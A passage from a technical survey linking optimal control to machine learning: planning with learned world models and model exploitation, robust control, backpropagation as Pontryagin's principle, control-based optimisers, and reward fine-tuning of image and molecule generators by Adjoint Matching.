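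| System | Test | Success | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | Real arm: grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 16 s per action |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | Real arm: pick and place a cup / a box, with two intermediate goal pictures | 80% / 65% | 16 s per action |
| RoboJEPA, largest model (2026) | Real arm: grasp / lift / pick and place, with the final picture only | 67% / 50% / 27% | Several seconds on many processors |
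| LeWorldModel (2026) | Average of four simulated tasks | 82.4% | 0.73 s |
| Fast-JEPA (2026) | The same four tasks | 96.5% | 0.011 s |

The real-robot figures rest on 10 trials per laboratory for V-JEPA 2-AC and 30 per task for RoboJEPA, so differences of a few points mean little. The simulated tasks may be too easy to show what planning adds. In the same comparison, GC-IDM, a network trained to map the current image and the goal directly to an action, reached 96.3 per cent. Fast-JEPA's success rate fell to 73.8 per cent when the targets or the surroundings moved during the task.

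### Goals beyond the end of the plan

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking and placing than the much larger RoboJEPA models, and the intermediate pictures are a likely reason. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested how far ahead such planners can work. Its 16 simulated tasks take an expert between 16 and 53 control steps, but the planner predicted only five steps ahead. When the planner received only the first picture and predicted everything after it, it succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Replanning from a new picture at every step raised this only to 30 per cent. Predicting 30 steps ahead raised the two success rates to 36 and 52 per cent.

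Better prediction would not have helped much. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Planning five steps ahead then succeeded 92 per cent of the time for targets five steps away, but 41 per cent for targets 20 steps away, compared with 40 per cent for the learned model at that distance. Using a predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range either.

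The planner fails because it scores plans by their distance to the goal, which also made the one-step planner useless in the example. Distance is a poor substitute for the value function when a task requires a detour, such as moving the gripper behind an object before pushing it. A short plan that begins the detour correctly ends further from the goal than one that heads straight for it. Giving the planner targets only five steps away raised success from 30 to 76 per cent, but Alrasheed and colleagues took those targets from an expert's run of the same episode, and a robot would not normally have such a run to draw on.

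Another remedy is to learn the value function and use it, instead of distance, to score plans. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests this on an agent that has to reach a point 100 steps away in a two-room world. With LeWorldModel and the cross-entropy method, the learned value raised success from 13 to 73 per cent. With a different world model, PLDM, success did not improve (52 per cent before, 49 after). *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) plans at several timescales instead. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, which raised success on goals 100 steps away from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent.

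### When the optimum is fragile

A better score and a longer search bring a planner closer to the optimal controller for its model, but that may not be the controller we want. Engineers learned to doubt it well before anyone planned with neural networks.

The LQR assumes that the controller can read the whole state. When it can, the loop tolerates large actuator errors. In the example, it remains stable if the actuator delivers anything from about a quarter to 2.7 times the commanded input. When sensors give only part of the state, with noise, engineers add a *Kalman filter*, which computes the best estimate of the state from the measurements so far. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the LQR acting on this estimate gives the lowest average cost of any controller. Many engineers expected this combination to be as tolerant of errors as the LQR alone.

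John Doyle showed in 1978 that an optimal controller need not be robust to errors in its model. The abstract of his paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, reads "There are none." His counterexample has a state of two numbers. When the cost weights the state 60 times as heavily as the input, and the disturbances are 60 times as strong as the sensor noise, Doyle's formulas show that the optimal loop becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1 per cent stronger than in the model. Increasing these ratios can make the tolerance arbitrarily small. The cost contains no term for model errors, so the optimisation does nothing to preserve a margin against them.

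A planner with a learned world model also works from an estimated state, a latent state computed from camera images, and its model's error is much larger than 1 per cent. Its search creates a further problem. Suppose that 9,000 candidate plans are all equally bad and that the model's errors in predicting their costs are random and independent. The plan with the lowest predicted cost will then look about 3.8 standard deviations better than it is, because it is the plan whose cost the model underestimated most. Researchers call this *exploitation* of the model, and a more thorough search makes it worse.

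Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current best plan after every round of search. They used DINO-WM as the model, on a task in which an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The cause was an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far actions moved the agent and the planner chose actions that were too large.

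This was the worst case for the cross-entropy method, but not an isolated one. Tian and colleagues tested three world models with two search methods on several tasks. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the others, it failed on at most 8 per cent. The predicted cost did not distinguish good plans from bad ones, because the search had made it low for both.

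*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, and proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The theorem establishes that such a pair of policies exists, but how often a planner picks the worse one depends on the search, as the experiments show.

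### Guarding against a wrong model

Doyle's example encouraged the development of *robust control*, which designs a controller for a range of possible plants instead of one. Suppose the growth factor in the example could be anything from 1 to 1.8. The LQR's gain of 0.79 fails at the upper end, where the state would grow by 1 per cent a step. A gain of 1.4 shrinks the state to at most 0.4 of its size at each step across the whole range. But if the factor is in fact 1.2, the cost from x = 1 is 3.08 with this gain, 58 per cent more than the LQR's 1.95.

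Shen and Chou (2026) apply the idea to learned dynamics in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. For each candidate plan, their program computes a set guaranteed to contain every state that the learned model could reach from slightly different starting points, and it penalises plans for which this set is large or touches an obstacle. They ran it on a real pushing task and on systems of up to 72 dimensions. The guarantee covers only the learned model's motion, so it can fail for the real system if the model has the wrong step length, as on the wall task.

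A second approach penalises plans for which the model is probably wrong. One common method trains several predictors and adds a penalty where their predictions differ. On the wall task, this raised the success of the final plan from 39 to 61 per cent. But predictors trained on the same faulty data can make the same error, which the penalty then misses. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the actions that led from one latent state to the next. Their planner penalises a plan if the actions inferred from its predicted states differ from those in the plan. This raised success to 76 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time. Correcting the recorded positions and retraining the model gave 82 per cent, but the difference from 76 per cent could be due to chance. In five of seven settings where the original planner rarely lost a solution, the check lowered success,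 sometimes substantially, so it is worth adding only where a test has revealed a problem.

The simplest protection is to rely less on the model, by planning over fewer steps or searching for less time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. In the normal procedure for the wall task, where the search stops after ten rounds and the agent can replan, success was 88 per cent without the check and 89 per cent with it. But short plans failed in the experiments of Alrasheed and colleagues, where the goal lay beyond the fifth step. A horizon short enough to trust the model may be too short for the task. A learned value function can cover the remaining distance, but it is another model with its own errors.

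Alrasheed and colleagues also tried restricting the choice of actions. A robot policy trained on demonstrations proposed eight action sequences at each step, and they used the world model only to choose among them, with nearby targets from an expert. Success rose from 65 to 77 per cent, and no task got worse. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions, success stayed near zero because none of the eight proposals was good.

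## Training a neural network as an optimal control problem

Random search can find a robot's next few actions, but it would be far too slow for choosing the millions of weights in the world model. If we treat the network's layers as time steps and its weights as control inputs, Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that the best weights must meet.

### The maximum principle in full

Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate f(x, u), starts at a known value and runs until time T. The engineer wants inputs u(t) that minimise a final cost Φ(x(T)) plus a running cost L(u) added up along the way. The principle uses a quantity called the *Hamiltonian*,

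H(x, p, u) = p · f(x, u) + L(u),

where p is the adjoint. The first term measures how much the present motion adds to the final cost, and the second is what the input costs now. If the inputs are optimal, three conditions hold:

1. The state runs forward from x(0) according to dx/dt = f(x, u).
2. The adjoint runs backward according to dp/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ p. It starts from p(T), the derivative of Φ with respect to the final state.
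3. At every moment, u(t) minimises H over all permitted inputs, with x(t) and p(t) held fixed.

The third condition replaces a search over whole schedules of inputs with a separate, much smaller search at each moment. Pontryagin gave the adjoint the opposite sign, so in his version the best input maximises H, hence the name "maximum principle". Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* that this condition is stronger than requiring the derivative of H to be zero. It also applies when the input can take only separate values, such as on and off, so that H has no derivative with respect to it.

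### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

For a layered network x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)) with a loss at the end, the corresponding equations are

p(k) = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ p(k+1) and gradient for w(k) = (∂f/∂w)ᵀ p(k+1).

A simple example network has two layers with one number in each and computes x(k+1) = x(k)(1 + w(k)). It starts from x(0) = 1, both weights are 0.1, the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error.

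- **Forward:** x(1) = 1.1 and x(2) = 1.21, so the loss is 0.312.
- **Backward:** p(2) = 1.21 − 2 = −0.79, and p(1) = −0.79 × 1.1 = −0.869.
- **Gradients:** for the second weight, p(2) x(1) = −0.79 × 1.1 = −0.869. For the first, p(1) x(0) = −0.869 × 1 = −0.869.

The value of p(1) means that raising x(1) by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0087. The two gradients are equal because swapping the weights would not change the output. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises both weights to 0.187 and the output to 1.41, and further steps bring the weights to 0.414 and the output to 2.

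Rodríguez Abella and colleagues derive backpropagation for networks of any width by treating each layer's equation as a constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivatives with respect to the multipliers to zero gives the forward pass. Doing the same for the states gives the backward pass, in which the multipliers are the adjoints (up to sign). The derivatives with respect to the weights should also be zero at the optimum, but nobody can solve those equations directly for a real network, so training uses gradient descent to approach a solution.

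With the adjoint, one backward pass gives all the gradients and takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Estimating them by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take about 20 million runs per update for DINO-WM's predictor, one for each weight.

### From flight paths to neural networks

Control engineers were using this calculation well before it became standard in machine learning. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 published gradient methods that start from a guessed schedule of inputs, run the system forward and the adjoint backward, and adjust the input at each moment to lower the cost. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) lists flight paths and resource allocation among the early applications. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in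 1962 so that it needed only the chain rule, and in 1973 he used the method to adjust a controller's parameters.

Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient version for arbitrary networks of calculations in 1970, though *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) notes that he did not mention neural networks. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recounts how machine learning researchers then reinvented the method several times before David Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in the 1980s. In *A theoretical framework for back-propagation* (1988), Yann LeCun used Lagrange multipliers, as above, to set out the connection with optimal control.

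### Residual networks and the right discretisation

Researchers returned to the connection after residual networks became popular, because these networks resemble Euler's method for solving differential equations. The two-layer example is a residual network in which each layer adds w(k)x(k) to the state. The corresponding differential equation is dx/dt = wx, and its adjoint equation is dp/dt = −wp.

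A training method can be derived in two ways, which do not necessarily give the same result. One is to build the layers first and then differentiate them, as backpropagation does. The other is to write down Pontryagin's conditions in continuous time and then divide them into steps. *Structure Preserving Deep Learning* (Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2020) calls these "discretise-then-optimise" and "optimise-then-discretise".

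Rodríguez Abella and colleagues show that using the *symplectic* version of Euler's method for the adjoint avoids the error and possible division by zero that the ordinary version introduces. The symplectic version uses the later adjoint in the correction, p(k+1) = p(k) − w(k)p(k+1), which rearranges to the backpropagation formula, p(k) = p(k+1)(1 + w(k)). Applying the ordinary version to the adjoint as well gives p(k+1) = p(k) − w(k)p(k). In the example, p(1) is then −0.79 / 0.9 = −0.878, not −0.869. This 1 per cent error compounds, so in a network with 100 such layers, the adjoint at the first layer would be 2.7 times too large. A weight of exactly 1 would cause a division by zero.

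The difference arises because only the symplectic rule keeps the product p(k)δx(k) constant from layer to layer. This product is the effect of a small disturbance δx on the final loss, so it must be the same at every layer. In the example, each layer multiplies the disturbance by 1.1 and the symplectic rule divides the adjoint by 1.1, so the product does not change. The naive rule multiplies the adjoint by 0.9 instead, so the product shrinks by 1 per cent at every layer (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

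Sanz-Serna (2015) explains in *Symplectic Runge-Kutta schemes for adjoint equations, automatic differentiation, optimal control and more* that this holds for the whole family of Runge–Kutta solvers, including Euler's method. The two routes agree exactly when the solver is symplectic. Software that automatically differentiates a solver's steps therefore performs a symplectic calculation, usually without its user knowing. If the forward solver is not symplectic, the adjoint may approximate its continuous equation less accurately than the state does, even though the gradient is exact for the network as built. *Deep learning as optimal control problems* (2019) derives the matching conditions for networks based on more elaborate solvers than Euler's.

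The constant product also explains a difficulty in training deep networks. If every layer halves a disturbance, the backward pass also halves the adjoint at every layer, and after 50 layers less than a quadrillionth of it remains. The first layers then hardly learn, which is known as the *vanishing gradient* problem. A network that strongly suppresses input noise therefore also suppresses its training signal. Residual layers reduce the problem because each multiplies a disturbance by one plus a correction. Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto restricted each weight matrix to the form S − Sᵀ − γI, where S is any matrix, I is the identity and γ is a small positive number. Without the nonlinear function in each layer, S − Sᵀ would only rotate the state and γ would damp it slightly. Celledoni and colleagues caution that the nonlinear function changes this behaviour, so the form does not guarantee stability.

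A trained residual network also may not approximate a differential equation, because its weights would have to change gradually from one layer to the next, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe a recent proof that as networks get deeper, their optimal weights approach those of the continuous problem, but the proof relies on an added penalty for weights that change too quickly across layers.

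### Training by successive approximation

Gradient descent uses Pontryagin's third condition only weakly, because it takes a small step towards a lower H where the principle asks for the minimum. Li and colleagues tried to use the condition in full. They started from the *method of successive approximations*, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the network forward with the present weights.
2. Run the adjoint backward.
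3. In each layer, replace the weights with those that minimise H, holding the states and adjoints fixed.

Since the third step treats each layer separately, different processors could work on different layers at once. But the basic method often diverges. Suppose the weights in the two-layer example must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. H is linear in each weight, so its minimum is always at one of the limits. The first round sets both weights to 0.5, which makes the output 2.25. That is slightly too high, so the next round sets both weights to −0.5, which makes the output 0.25, and the method alternates between these two results forever. This happens because the states and adjoints were calculated with the old weights and are no longer valid after such a large change.

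The extended method, E-MSA, adds a penalty, with a strength ρ, for weights that would alter the next layer's state or the previous layer's adjoint too much. With ρ = 2, the first round in the example brings the output from 1.21 to 1.80. Li and colleagues prove that in continuous time the loss falls in every round if ρ is large enough. They also prove that replacing the third step of the basic method with a small gradient step gives ordinary gradient descent with backpropagation. (The full maximum principle can fail for systems that move in discrete steps, so they work mainly with residual networks, for which it holds approximately.)

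In their first test, a 20-layer network with five numbers per layer learned the sine function. E-MSA needed fewer rounds than the gradient methods. When all weights started at zero, where the loss is almost flat, the gradient methods stalled for a long time, while E-MSA escaped quickly. Li and colleagues suggest that the optimisation routine used in the third step may explain this, because it estimates curvature as well as slope. On MNIST handwritten digits, E-MSA again learned faster per pass through the data, especially early on, but it was slower in computing time because each round took longer.

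### Optimisers from dynamic programming

Bellman's equation leads to a different method. Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2025), in *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, prove that backpropagation with gradient descent solves an approximate version of that equation, in which the value function is replaced by a straight-line approximation around the present state. Keeping the curvature gives *differential dynamic programming*, a method that engineers have used for trajectories since the 1960s. Its weight change in layer k has the form

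change in w(k) = a(k) + B(k) δx(k),

where δx(k) is the amount by which new weights in the earlier layers have already moved the input to layer k. The second term is feedback between layers during an update. Plain gradient descent has no such term, and each layer's step is calculated as if all the other layers stayed as they were.

In the two-layer example, the usual form of the method changes the second weight by 0.718 − δx(1). If the first weight has risen by 0.1, δx(1) is 0.1 and the second weight rises by 0.618, giving an output of 2.06. Without the feedback term, the output would be 2.18.

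The full method needs matrices of second derivatives that are far too large for most networks. Liu and colleagues approximate the curvature at the last layer by the outer product of a single vector with itself, and show that the backward pass preserves this form. For the remaining curvature they use estimates from existing optimisers. They tested the resulting optimiser, OCNOpt, on 14 combinations of network and dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data for five of them. SGD is gradient descent on small batches of examples, Adam also adapts the step size for each weight, and EKFAC uses an estimate of curvature.

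| Network and data | SGD | Adam | EKFAC | E-MSA | OCNOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 92.65 | 92.54 | 92.73 | 90.24 | 93.30 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 photographs | 71.26 | 70.04 | 71.85 | 61.42 | 71.92 |
| Residual, house numbers | 88.58 | 89.20 | 88.75 | 87.40 | 89.91 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 photographs | 82.94 | 85.66 | 85.65 | 75.60 | 85.85 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.78 | 71.96 | 71.95 | 62.63 | 72.24 |

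OCNOpt had the highest accuracy in 12 of the 14 combinations, but its lead over the best standard optimiser was at most 0.71 points and often less than 0.1. Liu and colleagues report OCNOpt's results with the best of several curvature settings, which gives it a small advantage. E-MSA did worse than all the standard optimisers in 13 combinations, by up to 9 points, so its fast start on small problems did not carry over to harder ones.

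In a separate test that changed only the feedback term, adding feedback to four standard optimisers raised accuracy on one type of network by 0.03 to 0.42 points. Feedback made much more difference when the step size was deliberately too large. Plain gradient descent then struggled to make stable progress, whereas the version with feedback converged almost smoothly. In practice, feedback may therefore be useful more for reducing tuning than for improving the final network.

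### How much the control view has improved training

For ordinary networks, the evidence so far supports optimal control more as a way to explain training than as a way to improve it. The largest network in these comparisons was a standard 18-layer residual network trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues leave transformers, the architecture behind most large models, to future work, and say that OCNOpt still needs more computation than first-order methods such as Adam.

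The most recent theory is further from practice. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, start from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which in control theory is the continuous-time form of Bellman's equation. They prove that a certain kind of smooth layer computes an exact solution of one such equation, and that the layer's weights encode the equation's starting data. For residual networks, they show that the forward and backward passes together follow Hamilton's equations, the same pair of equations that appears in the maximum principle. Their experiments check the algebra, confirming the central identity to about 16 decimal places, but the paper does not propose a faster way to train.

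*Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to the whole training process. Here time is the progress of training, the state is the full set of weights, and the input is the *learning rate*, the size of each gradient step. The equation gives the best learning rate as a feedback rule, but the rule depends on the value function, which in general has no formula. The problem becomes much simpler if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

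The control view has been more useful where ordinary gradient descent does not apply or lacks good alternatives. In 2018, Qianxiao Li and Shuji Hao used the maximum principle to train networks whose weights can take only a few discrete values. This restriction saves memory but leaves no gradient to follow. Others have used the principle to speed up training against an attacker who alters the input images, treating the attacker as a second player who also chooses control inputs.

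Liu and colleagues also tested OCNOpt on *neural ODEs*, which Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. In these models, a network gives the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver runs the resulting differential equation to produce the answer. OCNOpt beat both Adam and SGD on eight of nine tasks, by 4.4 points on one that involved recognising words from recorded movements, but it needed 10 to 40 per cent more memory. There was no existing second-order method to compare it with. Liu and colleagues also used it to optimise the running time T, whose only equivalent in an ordinary network is the number of layers. On CIFAR-10, T settled at about half its usual value, which cut training time by 19 per cent. A first-order method that also optimised T saved 4 per cent and ended with an accuracy 1.2 points lower.

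## Steering image and molecule generators with stochastic optimal control

A flow model is a neural ODE that turns noise into a sample. Optimal control can change what a trained flow model produces by adding a term to its equation and penalizing the size of that term. Developers use this to make an image generator's pictures more appealing or closer to the caption, and chemists can use it to find the likely shapes of a molecule. Many generators also add noise at every step. Steering them requires *stochastic optimal control*, which chooses inputs for systems with random disturbances.

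### The control problem

Let time run from 0, when the state X is pure noise, to 1, when it is a finished image. The generator follows the stochastic differential equation

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB.

The drift b comes from the trained network, dB is a small random kick, and the *noise schedule* σ(t) sets the size of the kicks. The controller adds an input u:

dX = [b(X, t) + σ(t) u(X, t)] dt + σ(t) dB.

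A reward function r scores the finished image. It is usually another neural network, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of images. The controller should maximise the expected value of

r(X(1)) − ½ ∫ |u(X, t)|² dt.

Without the second term, the best controller would produce the highest-scoring image every time. The term resembles the LQR's penalty on control effort. On average, it also equals the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the distributions of steered and unsteered paths from the same starting noise. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

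Suppose for a moment that the penalty applied only to the finished images. The task would then be to choose a distribution p that maximises the average of r(x) − log[p(x)/p_base(x)], where p_base is the distribution of the unsteered generator's images. At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every image, because otherwise shifting some probability from an image with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the average. Solving for p gives

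p(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An extra point of reward makes an image about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, take this reweighted or *tilted* distribution as the goal.

A simple example is a generator that produces a single number from a standard normal distribution, with reward r(x) = x. The base density is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(x) gives a density proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2), which is a normal distribution whose mean has risen from 0 to 1 and whose variance is still 1.

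### Starting noise and the memoryless schedule

Solving the control problem does not usually produce this distribution, because the controller cannot choose the starting noise. Every starting point keeps its original share of the output, regardless of how good the images it leads to are. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the *initial value function bias*, because it enters the formula for the steered distribution through the value function at time 0.

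In the example, suppose the finished number has correlation ρ with the starting number. From a given start X(0), the unsteered result is normal with mean ρX(0) and variance 1 − ρ². Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(x) raises its mean by its variance, so the best controller adds 1 − ρ² to every result. The steered numbers therefore have the correct mean of 1 only when ρ = 0. With ρ = 0.7, their mean is 0.51. With ρ = 1, the start fully determines the result, as it does when a flow model runs without noise, so steering has no effect.

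A schedule is *memoryless* if the finished sample is independent of the starting noise. Developers can choose such a schedule without retraining the generator, because the same trained network can run with more or less noise. As long as the program adjusts the drift to match, the finished images have the same distribution. For a common type of flow model, whose training states are t × image + (1 − t) × noise, the memoryless schedule is

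σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t),

and the drift becomes 2v(X, t) − X/t, where v is the velocity that the network has learned. The noise level is 4.2 at t = 0.1, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 0.9. It is infinite at t = 0, so the first kicks wipe out all trace of the starting noise. (In practice, the program shifts the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero.)

The noise is necessary only during fine-tuning. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that after training with the memoryless schedule, the model can generate samples from the tilted distribution with any other noise schedule, including one with no noise. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that training with a schedule that is not memoryless restricts the model to that schedule. An earlier remedy by Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues was to train a second model to pick better starting noise, which required solving two control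 problems.

### Adjoint Matching step by step

The optimal control is u = −σ∇V, where the value function V is the lowest expected future cost. It pushes the state in the direction that lowers V fastest. For an image, V is far too large to tabulate. One older approach differentiates the whole simulation with respect to the controller's parameters, which is often unstable. Another fits the control to sample paths and weights each path by how likely it would be under optimal control, but the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the dimension.

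Adjoint Matching turns the problem into a regression. The program keeps the original generator as a fixed base and trains a copy of it:

1. It generates a batch of images with the copy, using memoryless noise, and stores all the intermediate states.
2. It computes the gradient of the reward at each finished image. The negative of this gradient is the final value of the adjoint, ã(1).
3. It carries the adjoint backward along the stored path according to dã/dt = −(∂b/∂x)ᵀ ã, where b is the drift of the base model.
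4. It adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between the copy's control u(X, t) and the target −σ(t) ã(t) at the stored states. Then it starts again with new images.

The adjoint in step 3 is called *lean* because it omits the derivatives of the control and of the penalty, which appear in the full adjoint equation. These terms cancel on average at the optimum, so they can be left out, which saves computation and can reduce the noise in the targets. Away from the optimum, the lean adjoint does not give the true gradient of the objective, but the optimal control is still the regression's only stationary point.

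In the one-number example, ã(1) is −1, and solving the equation backward gives ã(t) = −t/(t² + (1 − t)²). Halfway through, ã is −1 and σ is 1.41, so the target control is 1.41, which means the copy's velocity should be 1 higher than the base model's at that point. The penalty for the full run is 0.5, which equals the divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. If the program then runs the copy with its new velocity and no noise, the results still have a mean of 1.

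The 2024 paper derived the lean adjoint heuristically, then checked that it had the right optimum. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026), in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, derive it from the version of Pontryagin's principle for random systems. They show that the training follows a continuous form of the method of successive approximations, which Li and colleagues adapted for training classifiers. Noise had previously prevented this approach because it adds an unknown random term to the adjoint equation. The derivation also shows that the lean version is no longer valid when the size of the noise depends on the state, because the omitted terms then matter. Restoring them improved the results in their experiments.

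### The 2024 experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method at Meta on a text-to-image flow model that generates compressed versions of 512 by 512 pixel images. The reward was the score from ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ makes the control penalty matter less. They used other networks to evaluate the results on 1,000 new captions: CLIPScore for the match with the caption, HPS v2 for human preference, and DreamSim for how much images with the same caption differ.

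Among the methods compared, DRaFT-1 and ReFL pass the reward's gradient back through a single late step and have no control penalty. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images. The continuous adjoint method solves the same control problem as Adjoint Matching by differentiating the simulation. All methods had roughly the same computing time. The figures below are for generation without noise.

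| Method | CLIPScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Continuous adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the higher λ, Adjoint Matching scored as well as DRaFT-1 on human preference and kept much more diversity, but it still lost about a third of the base model's diversity. DPO kept nearly all of it because it hardly changed the model. Meta's base model was proprietary, but *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) later reported the same trade-off between quality and diversity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, whose weights are public.

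### Cheaper versions

Adjoint Matching is slow because the heavy noise in step 1 requires many small time steps, and step 3 has to differentiate the base network at each one. The one-number example avoided the second problem because its linear drift gave a formula for the adjoint.

*Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) creates the same situation for real image generators. It replaces the base drift with a linear one and changes the final cost to compensate. The optimal steered process stays exactly the same, but the adjoint is now the gradient of the final cost multiplied by a known function of time. Instead of storing noisy paths, the program now generates a finished image in ten noise-free steps and adds noise to it to obtain an intermediate state.

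The new method reached a score of 23.16 in 16 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the preference model PickScore as the reward. Adjoint Matching reached 23.00 in 64 GPU-hours, and the base model scored 20.34. Peak memory for the adjoint calculation fell from 73.6 to 1.6 gigabytes. Shin and colleagues prove that training can settle at the optimal control, but not that it always will.

*Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives up the exact tilted distribution for speed. The researchers generate samples without noise and add the control directly to the equation instead of through σ, so it can still move the sample. In the one-number example, applying this control over the whole run with the ordinary squared penalty would give a mean of π/2 (about 1.57) instead of 1. They also carry the adjoint back through only the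 last few steps, where the reward affects the image most. On FLUX.2-Klein, a generator with 4 billion weights, using only the last step cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds.

Shortening the backward pass seems to have helped more than removing the noise. Guo and colleagues tested both changes on a smaller generator, SiT-XL/2, whose HPS v2 score was 0.183 before fine-tuning. When the backward pass covered all 50 steps, the noisy version scored 0.279 and the noise-free version 0.290. When it covered only the last ten, they scored 0.319 and 0.316, respectively.

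### One regression behind many methods

Researchers have derived fine-tuning methods from reinforcement learning, direct differentiation of the reward, and optimal control. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these methods, including DRaFT, ReFL and Adjoint Matching, amount to the same regression. Each trains the network to match the base model's output plus an estimate of the gradient of the value function. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate this gradient and how much weight they give to each denoising step.

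Methods that use the gradient of the reward give fairly steady estimates, but many of them predict the finished image from an early state that is mostly noise, which badly biases the estimate. Methods that use only reward scores avoid this bias, but their estimates vary widely, especially near the end, when the remaining noise barely changes the image. In a small test problem with a known answer, Lee and colleagues found that a somewhat biased estimate could beat an unbiased one for the same amount of computation.

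Lee and colleagues used this analysis to redesign several methods, including TempFlow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, their version tries more alternative continuations in the early steps, which largely settle these features, and fewer later on. It scored 0.97 with about a fifth as much training as the original. That fraction is an estimate, because they took the original's results from a published graph instead of running it again.

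### Steering without retraining

Fine-tuning is worthwhile when the same reward applies to many images. A user who wants one picture in the style of a particular painting would rather keep the weights fixed and compute the control during generation. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues say that such methods solve a separate control problem for each sample, heuristically and with more computation.

Litu Rout and colleagues published RB-Modulation in 2024. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished image, compares the prediction's style features with those of a reference picture, and changes the prediction to bring the two closer before taking the next step. This resembles model predictive control and, unlike PID steering, responds to the image in progress.

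OC-Flow, which Luran Wang and colleagues published the same year, optimizes the control over the whole path. It runs the flow forward from one starting noise, carries the adjoint backward, improves the control at every step, and repeats. The penalty keeps the path near the one the base model would have taken. Wang and colleagues applied the method to images, small molecules and peptides. OC-Flow needs several complete runs for each sample, but it evaluates the reward on finished samples instead of early predictions of them.

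The difference matters most for rewards with strong curvature. In the standard normal example, the reward −5x² favours numbers near zero. A controller that treats its prediction of the finished number as certain pushes too hard, because it ignores the noise still to come. Its push is 11 times the optimal one just after the start and 6 times halfway through. For the reward r(x) = x, the same shortcut gives exactly the right push. A training-free method can therefore work well with one reward and overshoot with another on the same generator.

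### Sampling the shapes of molecules

A molecule in warm surroundings constantly changes shape and spends more time in shapes with low energy. Its shapes follow the *Boltzmann distribution*, in which the probability of a shape x is proportional to exp(−βE(x)). Here E(x) is the shape's energy, and β is larger at lower temperatures. Chemists can often calculate E for any shape, but finding the likely shapes by trial and error takes a long time.

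The same control problem covers this task. The base is a normal distribution, and the reward is −βE(x) minus the logarithm of the base density, so reweighting cancels the base and leaves the Boltzmann distribution. The one-number example has this form, since the energy (x − 1)²/2 with β = 1 gives the reward r(x) = x, apart from a constant.

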